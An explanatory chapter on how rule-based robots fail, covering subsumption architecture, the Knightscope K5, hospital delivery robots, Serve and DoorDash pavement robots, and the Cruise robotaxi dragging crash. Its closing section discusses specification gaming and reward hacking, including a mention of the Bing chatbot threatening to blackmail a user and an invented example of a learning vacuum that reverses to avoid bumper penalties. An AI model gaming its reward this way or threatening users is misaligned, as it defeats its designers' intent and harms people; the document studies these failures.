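Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, published an influential early design of this kind in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Most mobile robots of the time passed information from sensing through mapping and planning to the motors, and they could not run until every stage worked. Brooks instead built the controller in layers, each of which added a complete behaviour to a robot that already worked.

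Layer 0 moves the robot away from whatever approaches and halts it before a collision. Layer 1 makes it wander, changing its heading about every ten seconds. Layer 2 finds a distant spot that looks reachable and steers the robot towards it. Brooks planned further levels, up to a robot that reasons about how objects behave.

A later layer takes control by interfering with an earlier layer's signals. It can *inhibit* a module, blocking its output for a set time, or *suppress* it, replacing its input with a different signal. The earlier layers keep running, so the robot falls back on simpler behaviour if a later layer produces nothing in time. According to the University of Auckland's teaching notes, *Subsumption architecture*, very specific sensor information typically activates the high-level behaviours, which can lift the suppression once they have finished responding.

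A "higher" layer in this scheme is later and more specific, not more important. When Brooks's simulated robot was following a corridor, layer 2 suppressed its wandering but not its obstacle avoidance, and the robot still steered around a box in its path. Brooks had decided for each connection what could override what. The physical robot, which had a ring of twelve sonars, spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

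Brooks recognised that the importance of a goal depends on the circumstances. In his example, a robot is inspecting railway sleepers, and getting off the track becomes far more important once a train is audible. A ranked list of goals can handle this if it puts leaving the track at the sound of a train above inspection. But if nobody had added an entry for landslides, the robot would stay on the track in front of one.

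A robot can also fail to respond when the condition for a response is met. Brooks's robot loses a new heading that arrives while it is already turning, and he says that messages between modules get lost quite often. Losing a sonar reading matters little because another soon follows, but losing the signal from a button that somebody presses once would matter more.

### The fight in Salt Lake Park

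The K5 is a security robot that the Silicon Valley company Knightscope builds and leases. It is egg-shaped and about five feet tall, and it weighs almost 400 pounds. In June 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, a city just southeast of downtown Los Angeles, put one on patrol in Salt Lake Park. The robot, officially named HP RoboCop, had an emergency alert button and the word "POLICE" on its body.

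NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that when a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pushed the button. A recorded voice told her to step out of the way. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she said. She thought the robot might need to see her face, so she crouched in front of its camera, but that didn't help either.

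Rudy Espericuta, who was with Guebara and her children, called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left on a stretcher. The robot had continued along its route between the basketball courts and the children's splash zone, playing a humming tune and occasionally pausing to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The city's police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to his department and that its calls went to Knightscope. The ringing Guebara heard was presumably one of these calls. She got no response, and it is unclear whether the call reached anyone at Knightscope.

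The following list is a reconstruction from what witnesses saw and heard. It is not Knightscope's own account of the robot's program.

| Rank | Trigger | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something is close in front | Stop and play "step out of the way" |
| 2 | A message to visitors is due | Pause and play "please keep the park clean" |
| 3 | Always true | Follow the route |
| Outside the ranking | Somebody presses the button | Ring Knightscope |

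On this reconstruction, pressing the button places a call but does not affect the wheels or the recorded messages. While Guebara stood close to the robot, the rule at rank 1 applied. When she moved away, the robot resumed its route.

The button may instead have ranked below the obstacle rule, perhaps with a behaviour such as waiting beside the caller. Guebara would have seen and heard the same things. The button rule would then be close to useless, because anyone who presses the button has to stand within arm's length of the robot. If the robot treats a person at that distance as an obstacle, the obstacle rule suppresses the button rule nearly every time.

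Narrow sensing probably explains why the robot did not respond to the fight itself. It had five cameras, but it would have needed software to recognise a fight from video, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had any. It also kept to the park's cement path, while the fight was in the car park. A person watching the video might have recognised the fight, but only Knightscope had access to the live feed, and the police were still working on getting access.

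Guebara's request for help was different because, assuming the ringing was a call, the robot registered the button press. A range sensor may give the same reading for somebody who is blocking the path and somebody who is asking for help, but the button distinguishes them. A better rule could have used the button press to make the robot stay where it was, skip the message about stepping aside and play a recording that told the person to call 911. This would have required no new sensor and no connection to the police, so this was a rule failure.

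The unfinished connection was a separate problem, and it can be written as a satisfaction argument. The requirement is that a person who presses the button gets help from the police. The specification is that the robot rings a stored number when somebody presses the button. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only on the assumption that whoever receives the call sends the police. The robot apparently met its specification, but the number belonged to the manufacturer, and nobody had made sure the assumption was true.

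The connection was probably the most important of these faults. If the call had gone to the police dispatch centre, officers could have set out while the robot was still playing its message about stepping aside. Fixing only the rule order would have made the robot stand still while the call rang at Knightscope, which would not have helped Guebara unless the robot had also played a message telling her to use her phone.

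*Incident 77* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, classifies the nature of the problem as "unknown/unclear" rather than as specification, robustness or assurance, the division Ortega and Maini used. That seems reasonable for a case with several faults. However, the entry's title refers to a robot that "ignored" a bystander, which suggests that it registered her need and disregarded it, though probably nothing in its program represented her need.

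It is also unclear how much harm the robot did. The woman was injured in the fight, and Espericuta had a phone, so the robot could have done harm only by delaying his call. NBC News does not report how long the group spent at the robot before he called.

### Whether people expected too much

Some people would say that the robot did nothing wrong and that Guebara expected too much from a mobile camera. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC News that people have little experience of such machines, so they get their expectations from films. He said a robot's speech changes those expectations dramatically. Visitors to the park nicknamed the robot R2D2 and Wall-E. Everyone the reporters interviewed admitted they didn't know everything it could do, and one woman asked whether she should still call 911.

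A robot's makers have no duty to meet expectations that come from films. Anyone who had waited for HP RoboCop to break up the fight would have misunderstood what the machine was for. Stacey Stephens, an executive vice president at Knightscope, preferred not to use the name "RoboCop" because, he said, it makes people imagine something that shoots and intervenes in crimes, whereas Knightscope's mission is to gather intelligence for law enforcement.

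Guebara's expectation had a better basis, because anyone who puts an emergency button on a machine marked "POLICE" is promising that the button will bring the police, or at least reach them. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* likewise says that a reasonable person would expect the button to call for help.

The police wanted the button to do this too. Lozano said calls would go directly to the department's dispatch centre once the robot was fully connected. So Guebara had understood the ideal specification correctly, and the design specification did not yet match it. Her expectation would have belonged to the ideal specification even if nobody had written it down, because a machine with an emergency button can't be working as intended if people press it in an emergency and get no help.

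In the department's defence, Lozano said that the robot was on trial, the programme was new and his officers were still developing procedures. The department was not advertising the unfinished features, and it had put up no signs in the park because it did not want to advertise the robot falsely. That justified not publicising the button, but the department should still have covered it, since the button and the word "POLICE" advertised the feature to everyone who walked past. Tape and a note saying "not in service, call 911" would have been enough.

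The robot may also have done some good. Lozano said that crime had gone down in its patrol zone, but conceded that this was hard to measure. A worker at the park's snack bar felt safer walking to his car after a late shift. The lease cost the city between $60,000 and $70,000 a year, and a patrol robot could be worth that purely as a deterrent.

Knightscope's theory of deterrence depends partly on people not knowing what the robot can do. Stephens confirmed that this uncertainty is integral to the robots' purpose, because someone considering a crime may overestimate the robot and go elsewhere. The theory is plausible, but the company can't limit this mistake to criminals. A witness who makes it may run to the robot instead of picking up a phone. The snack bar worker said people felt secure enough with the robot there to leave their children.

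Knightscope could keep most of the deterrent to thieves without this risk. The company and the police could have been vague about how far the cameras can see and who is watching the video, but still explained exactly what the emergency button does, because a witness needs to know that.

### The collision at Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) gives both the family's account and the company's.

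Harwin's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit her son's head, he fell face down, and the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward". The family said it ran over his right foot. Fortune (2016) reports that the foot swelled but was not broken, and that he also had a scrape on his leg.

Knightscope said in a written statement that a child left his guardians and ran towards the machine. It said the machine veered left to avoid him, but he ran backwards into its front quarter, "at which point the machine stopped and the child fell on the ground". Once the guardians had collected him and the path was clear, the machine resumed its patrol. The company called the incident a "freakish accident", apologised publicly and invited the family to its headquarters.

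The accounts disagree about who ran into whom and whether the robot stopped. Knightscope told reporters that the robot's video did not show it knocking a child down. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company describes the video as showing the robot veer away and stop before the child runs into it. The company's written statement differs slightly in that the robot stops when the child hits it. Neither version explains how a foot could have ended up under the robot.

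The statement adds that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not show the fault that an obstacle would cause. This could suggest that the impact was slight, but it doesn't help to decide between the accounts. In both accounts, a toddler hit a 300-pound machine hard enough to fall over, and the vibration sensor gave the same result as if nothing had touched it.

If the robot did keep moving, the explanation depends on what its other sensors detected. Knightscope said the K5 had nearly 30 sensors, including lasers and sonar, and could sense its surroundings from less than an inch away. If these could not detect a small child lying against the base, the sensing failed. If they did detect him but the robot was programmed to stop only for a vibration alert or a motor fault, its stopping rule was wrong. By the company's account, the robot may have had no fault, since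 even a well-designed robot can't always get out of the way of a running child.

Knightscope also pointed out that its K5s had covered more than 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours without any reported incident. That is somewhat reassuring, but it can't confidently rule out a rate of one accident every 8,300 miles or so, which is about one per robot for every 16 months of continuous running. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, a fleet that averages three accidents in 25,000 miles still has about a 5% chance of having none, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. The family also said a security guard had told them that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier, but this account is second-hand and conflicts with the company's record.

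Even by Knightscope's account, the robot's next action after a child was hurt depended on whether its path was clear. Once the boy's family had carried him away, it went back on patrol. The shopping centre's managers later took its robots out of service, but nothing in the company's description suggests that the robot itself could respond to an injury. A rule to wait for staff after any close encounter with a child might have been reasonable, although a robot that stops and stays put can also do harm.

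### The same robot on different wards

A robot can also keep to its task at the wrong time even when nothing dramatic happens. TUG, a box-shaped robot from Aethon, carries supplies around hospitals, finds its own way through corridors and lifts, and announces its arrival. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnographic data (workplace observations and interviews) from a hospital with a delivery robot of this kind. They found large differences between the medical units and the post-partum units, where mothers stay after giving birth.

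In Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, one staff member on the post-natal ward called the robot "a delight" and another called it "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a nurse said she had sworn at it and threatened to kick it in the camera because it kept announcing "TUG has arrived" while she was on the phone. Some staff did kick it. Another staff member complained that the robot "just barrels right on" in the corridor, whereas she stood aside for patients.

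According to Mutlu, the robot had the same default settings on both wards. Its behaviour suited the relaxed post-natal ward, but staff on the busier and more stressful oncology ward found it demanding. The robot made its announcement on arrival and had no response to a nurse being on the phone. As with the vacuum in the bare room and the child's bedroom, an observer might have inferred a different purpose for the robot on each ward.

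The wards differed in more than the announcements, so the study can't show how much of the hostility the announcements caused. Heavy traffic and clutter also got in the robot's way on the medical units. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, notes that critical situations were less frequent on the post-natal unit and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. Staff on that unit therefore got more out of the robot for less effort, which would itself make it more popular. The interviews show how people felt about the interruptions but don't establish whether patients received worse care.

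The automated trolleys that carry rubbish, food and medical equipment at St. Olavs Hospital in Norway speak because they have to warn people to get out of the way. *An automated box on wheels* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2021) reports that people found the talking robots funny and engaging, and suggests that this may help people accept them.

Part of the problem on the oncology ward would have been easy to fix. A robot that delivers to a ward already has some record of which ward it is on, so its programmers could give it a quieter announcement there, or none. This would need no new sensor, but somebody would have to ask the nurses what they wanted. Detecting that a nurse is on the phone is much harder, so it would be simpler to give the staff a button that silences the robot for ten minutes.

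## When stopping or pulling over does the harm

A silencing button would work because a nurse on the ward decides when to press it. Usually nobody is standing by to make such decisions, so designers give a robot a *fallback action*, such as stopping or pulling over, which it takes by default when its sensor readings are unclear or it detects that a part has failed.

Stopping is the obvious choice because a stationary robot can't run anybody over. Braking also requires almost no knowledge of the surroundings, whereas steering around something requires knowing what is on either side of it. Once the robot has stopped, people have time to come and look. For a vacuum in a bedroom, stopping is probably the best response.

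The choice still depends on an assumption, which the notation from the proof about indistinguishable situations makes explicit. As before, $h(w)$ is the sensor reading in state $w$, and $A(w)$ is the set of actions the designers would accept there. Let $f$ be the fallback action and $T$ its trigger. The designers are assuming that

$$f \in A(w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ such that } T(h(w)) \text{ is true}$$

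Specifying a fallback action, such as stopping or pulling over, means assuming that it is acceptable in every situation that can trigger it. That is a lot to assume, because a typical trigger is something like "path blocked" or "object not recognised", and the situations behind it may have nothing in common except poor sensor readings.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road, reaches the kerb ramp on the far side, and stops because somebody is standing on the pavement ahead. If the road behind it is empty, the stop delays the robot by a few seconds. If a wheelchair user is crossing behind it, the robot blocks their way off the road just as the lights are about to change. A robot that senses only what is in front of it gets the same readings in both cases. A rear camera would let it tell them apart, but it would also need a map that marks the ramps and a rule to move off a ramp before stopping.

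Makers of driverless cars call the state that a fallback action should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates how safe that state is. The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but doesn't require the remaining risk to be the lowest available.

### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

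On 13 September 2025, according to CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025), Mark Chaney-Gay was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement when he tried to overtake a Serve Robotics delivery robot. He went right, and the robot moved right too. He then went left, and it cut across him and braked hard. They collided, and the impact jolted him backwards but didn't injure him. CBS News writes that the robot slammed into him, but his description of it braking in front of him would also fit his running into it.

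Serve told CBS News that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and letting them pass had instead put the robot in their way. The company said the robot soon came to a full stop, what the company considers its fail-safe state, so that other people could proceed.

This statement covers two actions that need separate explanations. The robot was designed to give way, but it moved into Chaney-Gay's path. The part of the statement that CBS News published doesn't explain why. The robot may have kept moving aside based on outdated predictions, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step the same way.

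Serve had designed the robot to come to a full stop, however, and the stop worried Chaney-Gay most. He said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches when the robot stopped in front of him.

Serve's fail-safe state depends on the assumption that people can get past a stationary robot. That is true for somebody approaching from a distance on a wide pavement, but often false for somebody close behind. A scooter at 4 mph covers about 1.8 metres a second, so a rider who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 2.7 metres before starting to brake. If a robot cuts in one metre ahead and stops dead, the rider will hit it, so it would be safer for the robot to keep rolling slowly.

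To choose between rolling on and stopping, the robot would have to detect how far behind it the person is and how quickly the gap is closing. CBS News doesn't report whether the robot's sensors covered the space behind it. If they did, the hard stop was a failure of the braking rule, since a better rule could have used their readings; otherwise, it was a failure of sensing.

A fallback action is for when something else has already gone wrong. Stopping would have done no harm if Serve's robot had given way in the first place, but designers can't assume that everything before the stop worked. For each fault that could trigger the stop, they have to ask where the robot is likely to be and who is likely to be near it.

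### The police operation in Arizona

In June 2026 a DoorDash food delivery robot drove into an armed police operation in Arizona. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), an NBC News report, confirms the incident, and Mediafax, a Romanian outlet retelling a Futurism story, gives more detail. Officers were dealing with a weapons incident at a nearby house and asked the robot to leave. It stayed until they had finished, and then a company lorry collected it. DoorDash said the robot had behaved as planned by stopping and waiting safely while the police worked.

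By the company's account, the robot in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) had stopped making progress towards its customer. This was a problem for the officers because they couldn't get it to move.

The reports conflict about how much this mattered. According to Mediafax, officers had to adapt their plan for entering the house and making an arrest, but according to Prada, the robot did not directly interfere. Neither report establishes that anyone was harmed.

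There is also a good argument for the stop, which at least made the robot's position predictable. To leave safely, the robot would have had to locate the danger, and a robot that can travel at 20 mph might have driven between the officers and the house.

The robot was presumably a Dot, the model DoorDash developed itself. DoorDash's *Meet Dot* advertises test drives over hundreds of thousands of miles, "safely navigating road closures, construction zones, emergency vehicles". But recognising an emergency vehicle doesn't reveal what its crew is doing. A police car with flashing lights looks much the same beside a burst water main as outside a house with an armed person inside. Waiting may be fine at the water main, but the police may want the street outside the house empty.

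In this case the missing information was available, because the officers had told the robot what they wanted. A microphone could have picked up their voices. To act on the request, the robot would have needed either speech recognition and a way to confirm that the speaker was a police officer, or a connection to a person who could listen and choose a route out.

Waiting for the path to clear also assumes that the obstacle will eventually move. *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore) describes two pavement robots that met face to face while emergency workers attended to a man who seemed to be having a mental health crisis. If each robot was programmed to wait for the obstacle ahead to move, they were blocking each other. Random waiting times would usually break such a deadlock, because one robot would move first. Neither would need to recognise the other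 as a robot, as long as each checked again before moving.

Other evidence that stationary delivery robots get in people's way is anecdotal. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline in June 2026 that he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, as well as broken-down robots causing obstructions. John Roberts, who is campaigning for a suspension of the robots in Chicago, cited reports from other people that the robots had blocked emergency vehicles at crossings.

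### Why Cruise's cars pulled over

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks far more people than a robot that stops on a pavement. Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. According to Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, complaints about robotaxis disrupting the roads had been building up for months, including dozens from the city's emergency responders.

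Pulling over seems to solve this problem because the car gets out of the way before stopping. Koopman suggests that public criticism may be why Cruise's cars pulled over immediately after some collisions. This is a guess, since the only reason given in the published investigation is reaching a minimal risk condition.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a detected collision by pulling the car over out of traffic in many cases and keeping it where it was in others. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

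A car has to drive to pull over, even if only a short way, so pulling over is acceptable only if nobody is underneath the car or directly in front of it. After a collision, somebody might be in either place.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 that evening, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

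Cruise (2024) published the fullest account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and the published review is heavily redacted. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both documents present the company as favourably as possible. The times below come from Exponent's review and Koopman's reconstruction, and are given relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

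| Seconds | Event | What the Cruise car's system registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | A pedestrian; car at 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Tracks for both, but no prediction of a collision between them; car at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is still carrying her | Loss of continuous tracking |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | No braking yet; car at 18.4 mph |
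| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer | "Occupied space" ahead; car at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision on the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | The car stops | An unacceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Her legs, briefly, but with no classification or tracking |
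| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement | Wheel slip |
| 5.8 | The car starts to stop again | A mismatch in wheel rotation, treated as a fault |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | No person under the car |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped with its left rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman notes that without the wheel fault, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet.

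Sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably would not have avoided the collision, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. The Nissan hit the woman more than two seconds before that, so a car that braked in response would have had more than enough time. On these figures, Koopman seems right that the car could have stopped.

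The dragging had a different cause. The collision software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of tracked objects just before it. These positions came partly from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. By then the woman was so close and so low that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified the impact as a side collision, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

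The car's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. Exponent found that the collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. Software that recognised people better would have prevented the dragging only if it had also located her correctly.

The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, which met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in the car's map, led the software to reject the stopping place. If the software had identified the collision type correctly, or if the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

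A wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car stopped. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the wheel went over her, and the traction control reacted when her body held the car back. The software had no rule that combined these signals into a warning that somebody might be under the car. A rule for mechanical faults finally stopped the car, after a mismatch had built up between the left rear wheel and the others. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of the fault state prescribes a gradual one, which fits the three seconds the car took.

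Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the car apparently followed its rules, given its sensor readings and map. Cruise's remedy suggests that different rules would have avoided the dragging with the same sensors. The company recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and said that the car would have remained stationary with the updated version. The dragging was therefore mainly a failure of the rules, although poor sensing triggered it.

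A human driver wouldn't have needed to know exactly where the woman was either. Exponent says an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If such collisions happen independently, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, but one accident isn't enough to establish the true rate.

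### Choosing among several fallback actions

One remedy is to give a robot several fallback actions and have it choose between them according to the circumstances. Cruise's cars already did this for their own faults, with responses graded by severity. A car with a minor fault finished its shift. With a more serious fault, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. If its ability to drive was at risk, it pulled over somewhere safe. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and if it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

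This scale is sensible, but it ranks situations by how well the car can still drive, so a car in perfect working order with a person underneath it would rank at the top and be free to continue. The collision software took the surroundings into account but chose the wrong action because it had the wrong location for the impact. With more fallback actions, the difficulty therefore becomes choosing among them, and each action still has to be acceptable in every situation that leads the robot to select it.

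The selection rule can at least allow for its own mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody is under the car or against it, $D$ the harm of driving in that case, and $B$ the harm of staying put. Moving has the lower expected cost only if

$$p < \frac{B}{D}$$

Koopman says the injured woman would reportedly receive between $8 million and $12 million in settlement. A settlement is a crude measure of harm, but take $D$ as $10 million, and suppose that blocking a lane for a few minutes costs everybody else $100 in total. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 100,000. After the car has just hit an unidentified object, a view of one partly hidden leg isn't enough to establish that.

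A rule never to move after a collision would be wrong if the car had stopped on a railway crossing or just beyond a bend on a fast road, where staying put could kill somebody. To make an exception, the car would need information about where it is and what is approaching. Part of that would come from its map, which was wrong in San Francisco.

### Checking for people before moving again

Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anybody who might be underneath. Detecting nobody is not enough to meet this rule, because the sensors can miss a person, especially where the car's own body blocks their view.

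Suppose that after an impact there is an even chance that somebody is under the car, and that the sensors would miss such a person nine times out of ten. If they detect nobody, the chance is still about 47%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

A dedicated sensor under the car that misses only 5% of people would lower the chance to just under 5%, a large improvement but still thousands of times higher than one in 100,000. On these invented figures, even a good sensor would not justify driving off without further evidence.

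Remembering recent events can help, because those in San Francisco were very different from the events before an ordinary stop. The car had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds, recorded the Nissan's impact with her on camera, lost continuous track of her a few feet away and then hit something. Koopman recommends that designers account for people who drop out of tracking. A simple way to do this would be for the car to assume that a person who disappears close to it just before a collision is still there until it detects her somewhere else.

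If that rule applied at all times, a robotaxi would get stuck on every busy street, since people constantly disappear behind vans and bus shelters. Applying it only after a collision avoids most of these stoppages, because collisions are rare.

Smaller robots need a similar check before they reverse. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) reports a 2023 case at Arizona State University. According to the police report, a 73-year-old parking attendant waited for a Starship delivery robot to pass and then crossed behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her onto her back. It started to leave, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground.

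The excerpted police narrative doesn't establish whether the robot's sensors covered the space behind it. If they did, the robot needed a rule against reversing into an occupied space. If they didn't, a rule to stay still after any impact might have prevented the second reverse, provided the robot could detect the first impact. Detecting it would require only a bump sensor, which even the simplest robot vacuum has, but the rule would not have stopped the robot from knocking her down.

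### Asking a person

A remote human can recognise things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a siege or a pair of legs beside a wheel. Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona answered requests from the cars' software, but they didn't steer the cars or watch them continuously.

The car in San Francisco did send a request after the collision, but Koopman criticises the software for moving without waiting for a reply. The car paused for a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over when the remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. If it had waited, they could have intervened before the dragging began, though the car would have blocked one lane a little longer.

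According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote worker saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the workers to confirm this. If the notes are accurate, the staff had enough information to know the car shouldn't move.

A person checking remotely needs a working connection, pictures from the right cameras and enough time to look at them. The first video clips the car sent automatically showed the impact but not the dragging. The left side camera would have been the one to check, because it had the woman's legs in view.

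People at the other end of the link also need to know what to do. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Cruise initially recorded the collision as minor and did not correct this for two hours. The link did help rescuers, who used it to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

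In 2026, Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reported that almost every delivery company had moved to robots that navigate by themselves, with supervisors stepping in only when absolutely necessary. Some companies, such as Coco, previously had a person driving each robot remotely at every step. The article also reported that broken pavements and unexpected construction work often make the robots stall.

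The recent incidents suggest where remote supervision works badly. In West Hollywood, the robot moved across Chaney-Gay's path and braked too quickly for a supervisor to have helped, unless one was already watching. In Arizona, a supervisor would have had plenty of time to help, yet the robot stayed in place until the operation ended. Mediafax doesn't report whether the officers could speak to a supervisor or whether one tried to move the robot. The robots that Kassakhian saw broken down in Glendale may have needed somebody to lift them, which no remote operator can do. These reports are too few to show how often remote help succeeds, particularly since a robot that a supervisor steers out of trouble is unlikely to make the news.

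Supervisors can also fall behind when many robots need help at once. Suppose one person looks after 50 robots, each of which asks for help once in an eight-hour shift and takes three minutes to sort out. The supervisor is busy for 150 minutes, less than a third of the shift, and most robots get help quickly. If a power cut then turns off the traffic lights and 20 robots ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits 57 minutes.

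Engadget cites a forecast by the research firm Transforma Insights that the number of automated urban delivery vehicles will rise from 28,000 in 2025 to 559,000 in 2035. With one supervisor for every 50 robots, that many would need about 11,000 supervisors on duty if all the robots were working at once. Companies will have a strong incentive to assign more robots to each supervisor, and the robots will then wait longer for help.

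A robot also needs a fallback action while it waits for its supervisor to answer. Standing still for another few seconds would have been a good one for the car in San Francisco, but a robot that stood still on a kerb ramp would leave the wheelchair user in the road for the whole wait.

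## How these failures compare with specification gaming

AI researchers use the term specification gaming, mostly for machines that learn, when a system does what its instructions say but misses their purpose. The robots in West Hollywood, Arizona and San Francisco did roughly that, but there is no sign in the published accounts that they arrived at their harmful behaviour by searching for a higher score. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, people chose the full stop and the pull-over in advance.

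A robot with fixed rules makes a given mistake about as often as it encounters the situation that causes it. But a robot that learns may make the mistake more and more often if doing so raises its score.

### Two readings of the definition

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their definition doesn't mention learning, and one of their illustrations involves none. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. On this broad reading, a vacuum that plans its route for coverage has gamed its specification if it covers the whole floor but smears a puppy's mess across it. A bump-and-turn vacuum fits the definition less well because it has rules but no objective to satisfy.

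On a narrower reading, specification gaming requires something that finds a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues also mention a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers, and they say the machines in their examples exploit loopholes in the same way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking, a near-synonym, as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a long list of examples that mostly concerns specification gaming despite its title, calls the category somewhat vague but reserves it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A hand-written rule doesn't qualify on this reading, because no process selected the behaviour for its score.

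Not every entry on the same list meets its restriction. One entry describes Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening to blackmail a user, and gives the misspecified goal as producing the most likely next word. A program that predicts text may well produce threats in a hostile conversation, but it's hard to see what loophole this exploits.

Even the narrow reading requires a judgement about what counts as a hack. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised human experts and was widely admired. Krakovna and colleagues place such welcome surprises on a spectrum with unwelcome ones and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. They add that an exploited loophole is a good sign to someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm works.

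The broad reading of specification gaming groups failures by their result, while the narrow reading groups them by their cause, which is more useful for deciding what to repair. If a programmer wrote a bad rule, replacing the rule solves the problem. But if a learning process produced the behaviour, it may produce a similar one as soon as somebody blocks the first.

### A vacuum that learns to drive backwards

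In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Suppose a hobbyist uses it to teach a robot vacuum to get around a room quickly without hitting the furniture. The vacuum earns 1 point per second at full speed and half a point at half speed. It loses 20 points each time something presses its bumper, which covers only the front.

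The table gives invented results for three ways of driving for 40 seconds.

| Way of driving | Points for speed | Collisions | Bumper presses | Score | Score if every collision cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 40 | 4 | 4 | −40 | −40 |
| Slow and careful | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, backwards | 40 | 4 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

The hobbyist wants careful driving, but reversing scores best. The program can learn to reverse without any information about where the bumper is. At first the vacuum moves more or less at random and sometimes reverses for a while. Reversing earns points for speed and no penalties, so the program does it more often, until it hardly does anything else. The reward doesn't distinguish backing into a vase from backing across open floor.

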